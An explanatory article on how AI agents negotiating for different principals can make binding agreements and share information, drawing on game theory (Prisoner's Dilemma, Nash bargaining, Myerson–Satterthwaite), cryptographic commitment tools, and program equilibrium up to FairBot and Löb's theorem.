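# How AI agents can share information and make binding agreements

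## The problem of cooperation and the tools for binding agents

An AI agent is a software system that acts on someone's behalf, for example by searching catalogues, writing to suppliers and placing orders. An ordinary chatbot only answers its user. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. Two agents with different principals can often both gain by working together, but each may gain even more by breaking its word while the other keeps its own. Human traders manage this risk with contracts, courts, deposits and reputations. Game theorists, cryptographers and AI researchers have proposed counterparts for software agents. A few have no close human precedent because they depend on inspecting a program's source code, and people have nothing similar to inspect.

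Suppose a manufacturer wants to buy a batch of pressure sensors from a supplier, and the two companies use AI agents from different developers to negotiate. Each agent serves its own principal and owes the other side nothing. The buying agent sees only the selling agent's messages and cannot tell from them whether the supplier will keep a promise about quality or whether a claim about costs is true.

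Agents already negotiate and close supplier contracts at scale, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), though companies are still working out how much authority to give them. Exame's *Duas IAs podem fechar um acordo sozinhas?* (2026) describes Project Deal, an experiment by the AI developer Anthropic in which agents for 69 of its employees haggled over one another's goods and closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 without human intervention. Agents on a stronger model did better, and the people involved did not always notice. Every agent ran on an Anthropic model, so the experiment is weak evidence about agents from rival developers. Shoppers are more cautious. OpenAI launched a wallet for agents on 13 November 2026, and users must still approve each purchase, though OpenAI expects them to delegate within preset limits later, according to CNA's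 *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, letting AI agents pay for purchases*. Agents are also still unreliable shoppers. When Visa sent 22 of them shopping, only 57% of the trips produced a suitable purchase or suggestion, as Wahba reports in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026). The research firm eMarketer expects agents to complete $1.44 billion of US online retail sales from end to end in 2026, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026), which is a very small share of American shopping. But principals already bear the consequences of what their agents do, since the retailer Target now treats whatever an agent buys as authorised by the shopper, according to Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents*.

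### Why a promise is not enough

Suppose the two agents have agreed on a price and a specification, and each side has one choice left. The supplier can ship the grade of sensor it promised, or a cheaper grade that will fail within a year. The manufacturer can pay in full, or invent a quality complaint and withhold part of the payment. Each side chooses before it sees what the other has done, and the two will never deal again. Game theorists call this the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Keeping the bargain is "cooperating" and cheating is "defecting". In the table, the buyer's payoff comes first and the supplier's second.

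| | Supplier cooperates | Supplier defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Buyer defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If one side defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets 5, the temptation payoff, and the cooperator gets 0. Each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.

If the supplier ships good sensors, the buyer gets 3 by paying and 5 by cheating. If the supplier ships bad ones, the buyer gets 0 by paying and 1 by cheating. The buyer does better by cheating in both cases, and the same is true for the supplier, whose payoffs are symmetric. So both cheat and get 1 each, although both could have had 3.

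Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can do better by changing its own strategy alone. If both players cooperate, either can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. If only one cooperates, that player can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting. If both defect, a player that switched to cooperating would lower its payoff from 1 to 0.

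Talking beforehand, for however long, does not remove the incentive to cheat. If the selling agent writes that good sensors are on the way, the buying agent still does better by cheating, because the message does not change the payoffs in the table. It expects 5 rather than 3 if it believes the message, and 1 rather than 0 if it doesn't. The message also carries no information. Whichever grade the selling agent plans to ship, it does better if the buying agent pays, so it would send the same message either way. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that better understanding or communication cannot help in this game, because both players already know everything relevant about it.

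Talk does help players cooperate in other games, such as the Stag Hunt. Two hunters do best by going after a stag together, but a hunter who tries it alone does worse than one who settles for a hare. If one hunter says he will hunt the stag and the other believes him, the first hunter wants to follow through. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player still gains by breaking a promise to cooperate, even when the other player believes it.

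Political scientists have argued that rational parties fail to cooperate only when they lack information or cannot commit, and Dafoe and colleagues add that in practice the two problems are often entangled. The sensor deal has both problems, since the seller must commit to shipping the promised grade, and each side has private information. What the sensors cost to make and the most the manufacturer would pay are private facts, part of what game theorists call a party's type. Human commerce would have the same problems without institutions such as credit cards, consumer protection law and state-backed currency, each of which removes some of the ways a sale can go wrong.

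### Commitment devices

A commitment device makes an agent's promise binding, either by removing the option to break it or by penalizing the agent for breaking it. Dafoe and colleagues call the first kind "hard" and the second "soft". An army that burns its boats has made a hard commitment not to retreat. A supplier makes a soft commitment when it puts down a deposit that it forfeits if it ships cheap sensors. The deposit must exceed 2 points to deter cheating, because the supplier gets 5 points from cheating an honest buyer and 3 from dealing honestly.

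Commitment devices also differ in who has to agree to them. A party can set up a unilateral device by itself, for instance by taking a step that is hard to reverse, as a large firm does when it builds its products around one technical standard. A multilateral device takes effect only when several parties consent, and the standard example is a legal contract. Either type can be used for unconditional or conditional commitments. An unconditional commitment fixes an action whatever the other party does, while a conditional one makes the action depend on what the other party does or has committed to.

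A commitment device helps in the sensor deal only if it lets each side make its commitment conditional on what the other does. Suppose the supplier visibly and irrevocably commits to ship good sensors whatever the buyer does. The buyer then gets 3 for paying and 5 for cheating, so it cheats. The supplier gets 0, which is less than the 1 it would have got with no commitment. Offering both sides this unconditional device and letting each decide whether to use it doesn't help either, because choosing whether to bind yourself has the same payoffs as choosing whether to cooperate in the original table. If both bind themselves they get 3 each, if neither does they get 1 each, and if only one does, it gets 0 and the other gets 5.

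Suppose instead that the supplier binds itself to ship good sensors if and only if the buyer pays in full. This rules out the two cells of the table in which only one side cooperates. The buyer now gets 3 if it pays and 1 if it cheats, so it pays, and the supplier also gets 3. A conditional commitment from one side is enough, provided the other side can see it and has reason to believe that it binds.

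Such a promise is hard to build, because the supplier's action has to depend on the buyer's, and in this game neither sees the other move. One approach is to let the agents' programs read each other's source code before they act, which leads to the idea of program equilibrium. Another is to have everyone sign a contract. Dafoe and colleagues suspect that most conditional devices in society are multilateral because of this difficulty, though they give the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact as an exception. Each participating US state commits its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, on condition that enough other states do the same.

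Commitment devices that work on people, such as the threat of a lawsuit or public embarrassment, may not work reliably on AI agents. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) observe in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that one can describe such threats to an agent that runs on a language model, but nobody knows how reliably the agent will respond. Even if the model is altered so that it is sure to carry out the promise, the user can shut the agent down. A device that still works after a shutdown has to act on the agent's principal, or on assets that the principal has already put beyond its own control. Escrow does this by having a third party or a program hold the money until both sides have met agreed conditions. An assurance contract, the arrangement behind the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, does it by collecting pledges only if enough people make them.

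### Dividing the gain

A binding conditional promise gets the parties out of mutual defection, but it does not determine how they divide the gains. Instead of promising good sensors in return for payment, the supplier could promise good sensors with probability 0.4 and bad ones with probability 0.6 if the buyer pays, and only bad ones if the buyer cheats. Paying then brings the buyer 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 on average, which still beats the 1 from cheating, so the buyer pays and the supplier collects 4.2 on average. Both do better than without a deal, but the supplier gets almost all of the gain.

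The Nash bargaining solution is the usual benchmark for a fair split. It is the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over what each would have if talks broke down. In the sensor game, mutual cooperation gives each side a gain of 2 over mutual defection, so the product is 4. The greedy promise gives gains of 0.2 and 3.2, so the product is 0.64.

Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) describes a demonstration by the IT company in which a seller of a travel package will accept no less than $910 and a buyer will pay no more than $1,000. At a price p, the buyer gains 1,000 − p and the seller gains p − 910. The two gains add up to $90 at every price in the range, so the total can't be used to choose a price. The product (1,000 − p) × (p − 910) peaks where 1,910 − 2p = 0, at $955. Each side gains $45 there, and the product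 is 2,025. At $940 it would be 60 × 30 = 1,800. When both sides value money in proportion to its amount and have equal bargaining power, as here, maximizing the product always gives the midpoint of the range. An outside option can change that range. If the buyer found the same package elsewhere for $960, its real ceiling would be $960 and the midpoint would fall to $935.

In Cognizant's design, both sides submit their limits to an arbiter, an ordinary rule-based program with no language model, because people do not yet trust agents to negotiate binding prices. The arbiter splits the difference between the reported limits, whether or not they are honest. A buyer that understates its ceiling as $940 pays $925, which is $30 less than it would pay if it reported its true limit. Both parties also have to trust whoever runs the arbiter with figures they would not show each other.

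### The cryptographic tools

Cryptography can replace part of that trust. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main tools. The differences between them matter because each gives a narrow guarantee that people easily mistake for a broader one.

The simplest is the hash commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. A hash function turns any data into a short string of fixed length, and nobody has a practical way to work backwards from a good one's output to its input or to find two inputs with the same output. To commit to a price, the selling agent joins the price to a long random number, hashes the result and sends the hash. Later it reveals the price and the random number, and the buying agent recomputes the hash to check them. Without the random number, the buying agent could hash every whole-dollar price up to $10,000 and see which one matched.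 The seller cannot change the price after committing, and the buyer cannot read it before the reveal. The commitment doesn't ensure that the price is honest or that the seller will ever reveal it. An agent that sees the other side's number first may decide not to reveal its own.

Cryptographers call this a commitment, but it binds an agent only to a message, not to future behaviour. If both agents in the sensor deal seal the word "cooperate" in envelopes, exchange them and open them, each proves what it wrote earlier, but each can still get 5 rather than 3 by cheating. A commitment in the game theorist's sense also needs something that makes the agents do what they wrote.

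A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer computes the signature from the message with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check it. A valid signature is evidence that someone with the private key signed exactly this text, and it can be shown to third parties such as a court. Ordinary web encryption does not provide this kind of evidence. Allen and colleagues point out that a browser and a website protect their traffic with a key they both hold, so a user who shows somebody else a page from her bank could have forged it. A signature does not establish whether the signer will do what the text says, who stands behind the key, or whether the principal ever gave the agent permission to sign.

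A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A borrower can prove that her bank's website gives her a credit score above 700 without showing the rest of the report, and a supplier could similarly prove that its certified production cost is below some figure. The proof doesn't establish that the underlying data is accurate, so the cost figure needs a signature or some other tie to a source the verifier trusts. Proofs about large computations also take too much computing power. Allen and colleagues cite a benchmark in which proving that a neural network had run correctly took about a minute for networks of roughly 18 million parameters, which are tiny compared with current language models. An agent can use these proofs for a fact about a balance sheet, but not yet to show that a frontier model reached a given decision.

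Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. The travel buyer and seller could use it to find their midpoint price without an arbiter. It hides everything except what the parties can work out from the result, but a buyer who knows its own ceiling is $1,000 and learns that the midpoint is $955 can work out that the seller's floor is $910. The parties would do better to compute only whether a deal is possible. The method does not check that anyone entered a true number, it assumes a limit on how many participants secretly work together, and it leaves no proof for outsiders to verify. It is also slow. The fastest system that Allen and colleagues found for running language models this way takes about five minutes per token (a word or piece of a word) with a 7-billion-parameter model.

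A trusted execution environment (TEE) achieves a similar result with hardware. It is an isolated area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. The hardware can also issue a remote attestation, a signed statement of which program is running inside. Two firms could agree on a small negotiating program, load it into a TEE, check the attestation and then enter their private figures. This adds far less overhead than the purely mathematical methods. Allen and colleagues put the overhead below 7% for a language model of 8 billion parameters. The attestation only identifies the program, so the firms must still judge whether it is fair and free of bugs. They must also trust the chip's manufacturer and anyone with physical access to the machine.

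A smart contract comes closest to being a commitment device in its own right. It is a program on a blockchain, a public record that many independent computers maintain together, and it holds assets and releases them by fixed rules. In the basic case Chan and colleagues describe, one agent writes a contract that will transfer a sum to another under certain conditions and puts it on the blockchain, where the other agent can read it before relying on it. The contract then runs as written, including any mistakes. Its contents are public unless the parties add further cryptography, and it controls only the assets that somebody has locked into it. To use data from outside the blockchain, it needs a service called an oracle, which can certify where the data came from but not that it is true. If both firms in the sensor deal locked up deposits worth 3 points, and the contract could identify who had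 cheated, the temptation payoff would fall from 5 to 2 and both would do better to cooperate. The contract could easily confirm a payment made on the blockchain, but it would have to rely on someone's report of whether the crate held the good sensors.

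## Finding out what stands in the way of a deal

Which of these tools is worth using depends on what is blocking the deal. Escrow does not help two agents that cannot agree on a price because each is hiding its limit. A proof about production costs does not stop a supplier from shipping bad sensors once it has the money. Even two parties that trust each other completely and have nothing to hide can fail to agree if several deals would suit them both but each prefers a different one.

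### Why rational parties fail to agree

The standard account of untrustworthy promises and hidden information comes from the study of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from a puzzle. War harms both sides, so they would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement they expect it to produce, yet they sometimes fight. In his example, two players can divide $100 by agreement or fight over it. A fight costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so it is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each. Both therefore prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. Such a range of splits always exists if the parties can divide what is at stake and do not enjoy gambling for its own sake. Fearon concludes that an explanation of war has to show why the two states missed every bargain in the range, as well as why a state might gain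 from fighting.

One of his explanations is private information combined with an incentive to misrepresent it. If each player is sure of winning, each values the fight at $80 and no split of $100 satisfies both. They could correct this by pooling what they know, but each might get a better share by exaggerating its strength. A state's claim to be determined is then as uninformative as the supplier's promise of good sensors, because every state would make that claim if it won concessions. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true but had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier. A claim is more credible if making it requires a sacrifice that a less determined party would be unwilling to make. States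 do this by mobilising troops, which itself raises the risk of war.

His other explanation is the commitment problem, which can arise even when nobody is hiding anything, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Fearon's example, two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated meetings don't help, because a gunslinger who has been shot cannot retaliate. Fearon thinks a slower version matters more in practice. A state that is growing stronger would like to promise that it won't use its future strength to demand more, but nothing will hold it to that promise later. Its rival may attack now for fear of having to accept worse peace terms later. A manufacturer faces a similar problem if it could save money by redesigning its product around one supplier's sensor. After the redesign the supplier can raise the price, so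 the manufacturer may turn down a change that would have benefited both.

Fearon also considers stakes that the parties cannot divide, such as a throne, but finds this explanation less convincing because the parties can usually add side payments or draw lots. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem, because drawing lots works only if the loser accepts the result.

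Hidden information and weak promises don't explain which bargain in the range the parties will choose. In the $100 example, a player who can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer will claim just under $70. If both players announce such a demand and refuse to lower it, they fight even though each knows everything about the other and would have kept its word. *Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a game where an informed sender tries to influence a receiver, and concludes that the sender's leverage comes mostly from proposing first and less from knowing more.

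One can tell the obstacles apart by imagining each one removed. If the sensor deal would close once a court enforced every contract instantly and for free, the obstacle is commitment. If it would still fail with that court, but would close once each side also saw the other's true costs and values, the obstacle is hidden information. If it would fail even then, the parties disagree about terms. This test identifies what could have blocked a deal, which may not be what actually blocked it. *War Is in the Error Term* makes the related objection that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so chance decides individual cases.

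### What hidden information costs

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that hidden information alone can make some worthwhile deals fail under any bargaining procedure. Their theorem concerns one seller with one indivisible object and one buyer, and it makes these assumptions:

- Each side knows what the object is worth to itself and treats the other's figure as a random draw, independent of its own.
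- Each figure can fall anywhere in some interval, with positive probability density throughout, and the two intervals overlap.
- Both sides are risk neutral and value money in proportion to its amount.
- Either side can walk away if it expects to lose by taking part, and no outsider adds money.

Under these assumptions, no procedure can be both incentive compatible and ex post efficient. If neither side gains by lying about its limit, some trades that would have benefited both will not happen.

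The theorem covers every form of haggling, because a referee could replace any bargaining game and produce the same result. The referee would ask both sides for their true limits, work out what rational players with those limits would have done in the game, and impose the outcome. Neither side would gain by lying to the referee, because it would already have used any profitable lie in the original game. Economists call this the revelation principle. It means that better negotiators do not remove the loss, as long as each agent serves only its own principal.

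The standard example shows how large the loss is. Let the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c each be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A trade creates a gain equal to the gap g = v − c. The probability density of a positive gap g is 1 − g, since small gaps can arise in more ways than large ones. If the parties trade whenever v exceeds c, the expected gain is

∫₀¹ g(1 − g) dg = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

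Getting both sides to report their values honestly takes more than the trades are worth. A buyer with value v can imitate a buyer whose value is lower by a tiny amount ε. It then pays what that buyer would pay, but gets ε more value from each trade. To keep it honest, the procedure must give it more than the lower buyer gets, by at least ε times the probability of trading. If every worthwhile trade happens, a buyer with value v trades with probability v, so these increments add up to v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same argument, the seller must also get 1/6 on average. Together they need 1/3, but the trades create only 1/6, so an outsider would have to contribute the missing 1/6.

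Without an outsider, the parties have to give up some trades. Suppose they trade only if the gap is at least t. The buyer and seller then need (1 − t)³/6 each to stay honest, and the trades create (1 − t)²(1 + 2t)/6. The gains cover the cost of honesty when 2(1 − t) ≤ 1 + 2t, that is, when t is at least 1/4. At that threshold the expected gain is

∫ g(1 − g) dg from 1/4 to 1 = 1/6 − 5/192 = 9/64.

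Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no other procedure does better in this example. The parties miss 44% of worthwhile trades but lose only about 16% of the possible gain, because the trades they miss are the ones with the least to gain.

### Splitting the difference between stated limits

A familiar procedure reaches this best possible result, even though the buyer and seller don't offer their true limits. In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) analysed a game in which buyer and seller submit sealed offers. If the buyer's offer is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise, they don't trade. Cognizant's arbiter works in much the same way, splitting the difference between reported limits.

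In dollars, the example has value and cost each between $0 and $100. Suppose a buyer values the goods at $60. We assume for now that the seller reports its cost truthfully. If the buyer also reports truthfully, it trades 60% of the time at an average price of $45, for an expected gain of 0.6 × 15 = $9. If it claims a limit of $40, it trades only 40% of the time, but at an average price of $30, for an expected gain of 0.4 × 30 = $12. The buyer therefore gains more on average by understating its limit, even though it loses some good deals.

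The seller has the same reason to overstate its cost. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found, the buyer offers two thirds of its value plus $8.33, and the seller asks for two thirds of its cost plus $25. Our buyer therefore offers $48.33, while a seller whose cost is $40 asks for $51.67. They make no deal, although a trade would have created $20 of value. Under these formulas, a trade happens only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least $25, the same threshold as in the best arrangement.

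Fewer deals go through when the arbiter seeks a profit. Myerson and Satterthwaite also study a broker who controls the only channel between the two sides and sets prices to maximise its own profit. In the uniform example, the broker allows a trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least half the full range. The total gain falls to 1/12, half of what full trade would create, and the broker keeps half of the 1/12. A marketplace that runs the negotiation between agents could have the same incentive.

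Changing the theorem's assumptions can remove the loss. If the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, with each equally likely, a fixed price of 2 allows every worthwhile trade. This works only because no intermediate figures are possible. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two parties can trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough. They note in an earlier version that the loss also shrinks towards zero as the number of buyers and sellers grows. That may help agents shopping for a common product, but probably not two firms negotiating a custom part.

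In practice, the loss can appear as delay as well as failure to agree. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (1984) explains inefficient haggling with a model in which a buyer and a seller both want an early agreement, but their offers reveal information about their limits. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) cites a 2017 experiment by Lewis and colleagues in which an agent trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, failed to reach agreement with humans more often than an agent trained to imitate people.

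### When the parties can prove their claims

The theorem assumes that each side can only state its limit. If the parties can prove their claims, they may disclose hidden information even if no one demands it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with closed boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet about it, but cannot lie, because the buyer can count the apples later and enforce a guarantee.

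Suppose buyers assume an unlabelled box holds the average number of apples, 50. Sellers whose boxes hold more than 50 then label them, so the boxes left unlabelled hold 25 on average. Once buyers realise this, sellers whose boxes hold more than 25 label them too, and so on down to zero. Buyers then treat an unlabelled box as empty, and read "at least six" on a label as exactly six. Economists call this unraveling. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) also found that buyers assume any product information a salesman withholds is unfavourable.

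A seller haggling over price wants to hide low costs. A supplier with high costs would prove them to justify its price, so the buyer would take silence as a sign that costs are low. Similarly, a buyer with a low maximum price could show a cheaper quote from another supplier. If both sides revealed their limits this way, the loss that Myerson and Satterthwaite identified would disappear, and the two sides would only have to agree on a price.

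Grossman also covers quality that nobody can check directly. A manufacturer may be unable to test how well a supplier built its sensors, but it can see whether they fail within a year. If failures depend only on quality, not on how the manufacturer treats the sensors, the supplier can offer a full warranty instead of proof of quality. Offering less than a full warranty gives the manufacturer reason to suspect that the supplier expects failures.

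DiGiovanni and Clifton review the conditions under which unraveling stops. One is that disclosure costs money. If each apple is worth $1 and a certified label costs $10, sellers with more than 20 apples label their boxes and the rest don't. Buyers pay $10 for an unlabelled box, which is the average value of those boxes. A seller with 20 apples would also be left with $10 after paying for a label, so sellers with fewer do better without one.

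Unraveling also stops if buyers doubt whether the seller can prove anything. Suppose half of all sellers, whatever their boxes hold, have no way to certify the contents. An unlabelled box may then hold many apples. Buyers who reason correctly will value it at about 41 apples, and sellers who could prove a smaller number will stay silent, because buyers can't tell them apart from sellers who can prove nothing. This problem is likely between agents from different developers, since neither may know what evidence the other can produce or is allowed to share.

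The remaining obstacle is that proving one fact may reveal others that harm the party providing the proof. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a country that could avoid a war by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also learn which of two sites is its weak point. Its rival would launch a surprise attack if it knew the weak site, but not on a guess, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong site than it would gain by attacking the right one. The strong country may therefore refuse inspection, and the two go to war if the rival initially thought the country was unlikely to be strong. Fearon finds a similar problem before the war of 1904. Russia believed it could almost certainly defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Explaining to the Russians how Japan planned to win would have made the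 plan less likely to work.

A supplier that shows a buyer its accounts to prove its costs may also reveal who its own suppliers are, and the buyer could then buy from them directly. DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy is conditional disclosure, in which a party reveals its information only to a counterpart whose commitments prevent it from exploiting that information.

The table sets out how each obstacle tends to look from outside and what might remove it.

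| Symptom | Obstacle | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both sides like the terms, but at least one would gain by breaking them later | Promises that the other side cannot trust | A conditional commitment, backed for example by escrow or deposits |
| Each side discounts the other's claims, and talks drag on or collapse although a deal seems possible | Hidden information | Cheap, verifiable disclosure, or a warranty on something both can observe |
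| A party could prove its claim but refuses, because the proof would expose something else | Hidden information that is dangerous to reveal | Conditional disclosure, or a proof of the single relevant fact |
| Both sides would sign and keep several different agreements, but each insists on its own favourite | Disagreement over which good outcome to choose | A rule for selecting terms that both accept in advance |

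## Committing through programs that read each other

The sensor deal needs a conditional promise, even though neither company sees the other move. Each company can make that promise by handing its decision to a program that reads the other company's program before acting.

### The program game

In the program game, the buyer and the supplier each write a program to choose between "cooperate" and "defect", and they submit their programs at the same time. Each program receives the text of the other as input and returns an action. The companies carry out those actions and get the payoffs in the original table. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning a pair of programs such that neither company could do better by submitting a different one.

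The name comes from Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*. He started from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read. His program for the Prisoner's Dilemma uses both facts:

```
if the other program's text is identical to mine: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

If both companies submit this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate and each company gets 3. If the supplier submits a different program, the texts differ and the buyer's program defects. The supplier then gets 0 if its new program cooperates and 1 if it defects. Both are worse than 3, so the supplier has no reason to switch, and the same is true of the buyer. The two programs are therefore in equilibrium, and the companies cooperate in a game they play only once.

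Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 had already proposed essentially the same program. Ariel Rubinstein covered such games in his 1998 book *Modeling Bounded Rationality*. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013) credits Howard with introducing the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it.

The programs respond to each other's text, not to each other's actions. Promises that respond to actions can contradict one another. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two retailers that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. The sensor deal would have the same problem if the buyer promised to do whatever the supplier did and the supplier promised to do the opposite of the buyer. The text of a program is fixed before anything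 runs, so two programs that only compare texts always reach an answer. Tennenholtz also excludes loops from his programming language, so every program stops.

### Which agreements programs can enforce

Tennenholtz extends the idea to games with any number of players. Everyone submits the same program, which contains an agreed strategy and a punishment for each player. If all the texts match, the programs carry out the agreement. If one player submits a different text, the other programs play the strategies that hold that player's best possible payoff as low as they can. Game theorists call this payoff the player's minmax value. In the sensor deal it is 1 for each company, because a company that faces a defector gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating.

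A player who expects at least its minmax value from the agreement cannot gain by submitting another program. Matching programs can therefore enforce a very wide range of agreements, including lopsided ones. Under the earlier greedy promise, the buyer always pays and the supplier ships good sensors with probability 0.4, which gives the buyer 1.2 and the supplier 4.2. Both payoffs exceed the minmax value of 1, so matching programs can enforce this deal as easily as full cooperation. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so the parties still have to settle on one outcome.

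Tennenholtz's result covers only agreements in which the players randomise independently, and some games call for a shared lottery. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, two players each decide whether to fight or give way. If both fight, they get 2 each. If only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both give way, they get nothing. A coin toss to decide who gives way is worth 5 to each player. Suppose instead that each fights with probability p, independently of the other. Each then expects

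2p² + 10p(1 − p) = 10p − 8p²,

which is highest at p = 5/8, where it equals 3.125. Independent randomisation wastes value because the players sometimes both fight and sometimes both give way.

The commitment folk theorem of Kalai and colleagues also covers shared lotteries. It concerns commitment devices in general, meaning anything that chooses a player's action in response to the other player's chosen device, such as a program or a lawyer with a known negotiating style. The theorem shows that, for any two-player game with finitely many actions, a single set of devices can support in equilibrium every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least its minmax value. The players can also decline to commit and play the original game.

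In the proof by Kalai and colleagues, each player submits a proposed lottery over joint outcomes, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action.

- If the two proposed lotteries are the same, the devices add the two numbers, drop the whole part and use what is left to draw the outcome. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. In a lottery with equal odds, any result below 0.5 could mean that the first player fights and the second gives way.
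- If the proposed lotteries differ, or if either player has declined to commit, both players take their fallback actions.

In equilibrium, both players propose the same lottery, pick their numbers uniformly at random, and choose fighting as the fallback because it punishes the other player most. Neither can rig the draw, because adding any number to a uniformly random one and keeping only the fractional part gives another uniformly random number. A player who proposes a different lottery faces an opponent who fights, and gets at most 2 instead of 5. The device carries out the punishment automatically, so the threat works even in games where punishing hurts the punisher too.

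This proof depends on a fixed menu of devices. Celik and Peters, in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, observe that this approach restricts the available contracts to avoid an infinite regress, in which each contract depends on the other. Kalai and colleagues, for instance, leave out devices that respond to the other player's choice of fallback, though they say they do this for simplicity. Real companies can write contracts that aren't on any such menu, so a theorem without this restriction would be preferable.

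*Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2012) lets players write contracts in a formal language. Each contract can depend on the Gödel codes of the others, which are numbers that encode their full texts. A folk theorem still holds when nobody has private information, but when players do, these contracts generally support fewer outcomes than a central designer could achieve. DiGiovanni and Clifton address that case in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, an earlier version of their 2023 paper, by also letting players disclose private information conditionally.

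### The trouble with exact matching

Tennenholtz's program defects against any program whose text differs from its own by even one character. If the supplier's developer renames a variable or adds a space, the two programs still follow the same rule, but their texts no longer match, so both defect. Each company then gets 1, although both wanted to cooperate. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call such equilibria "very brittle". Developers working separately would almost never write identical texts.

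The companies can avoid this by agreeing on a text beforehand. Talking helps here, unlike in the original Prisoner's Dilemma, because a company that expects the other to submit a particular text does best to submit the same one. Kalai and colleagues compare the situation to a real estate office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They think it fairly likely that the two would choose the same contract if they could talk, and find it hard to imagine them doing so otherwise. Exact matching therefore works much like signing a joint contract, and is little use to agents that have not prepared for each other.

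A better test would depend on what the other program does, not on how its developer wrote it. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can answer such questions correctly for every program. Researchers have therefore looked for tests that work on enough programs to be useful. Some of these tests search for a proof about the other program, and others run it.

### Cooperation by proof

In 2014, Patrick LaVictoire, Mihaly Barasz and colleagues described a program known as FairBot:

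```
if there is a proof that the other program cooperates with me: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if the other provably does. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) works through the argument for two identical copies. The argument also applies to two FairBots by different developers, as long as both search for proofs in the same formal system and that system can verify how each program works.

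We write □P for "P is provable" in that system, which might be Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. By Löb's theorem, if the system can prove "□P implies P", then it can prove P. Let B be the statement that the buyer's program cooperates, S that the supplier's program does, and P that both do.

1. From the way the programs work, B is true exactly when □S is, and S is true exactly when □B is.
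2. If P is provable, then B and S are each provable, since P is just the two together.
3. If S is provable, the buyer's program cooperates. If B is provable, the supplier's program cooperates. So if P is provable, both cooperate, which means that P is true.
4. The system can follow steps 1 to 3 itself, so it proves "□P implies P". By Löb's theorem, it also proves P.
5. Proofs of B and S therefore exist. Both programs find them and cooperate.

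Löb's theorem is surprising because it seems to produce a proof from nothing. The proof uses a sentence L that is provably equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is provable too. The system can also verify that L is provable, so it can prove P. This shows that if L is provable, then P is provable. We assumed that if P is provable, then P is true, so if L is provable, then P is true. This is equivalent to L, so we have proved L. L is therefore provable, and P follows.

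A company can't gain by submitting a program that defects against FairBot. Such a program defects after a finite number of steps, and the formal system can check those steps. A consistent system therefore can't also prove that the program cooperates. FairBot finds no proof and defects, so the company gets 1 instead of 3.

An actual program cannot search through infinitely many proofs. It has to stop at some length and defect if it has found nothing, and the ordinary version of Löb's theorem does not guarantee that a short enough proof exists. Andrew Critch (2019) proved a version for bounded searches, which implies that two such programs still cooperate if they can search far enough. But searching through long proofs can take a lot of computation, and FairBot defects against any program whose cooperation it fails to prove, including some that would have cooperated.

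### Cooperation by simulation

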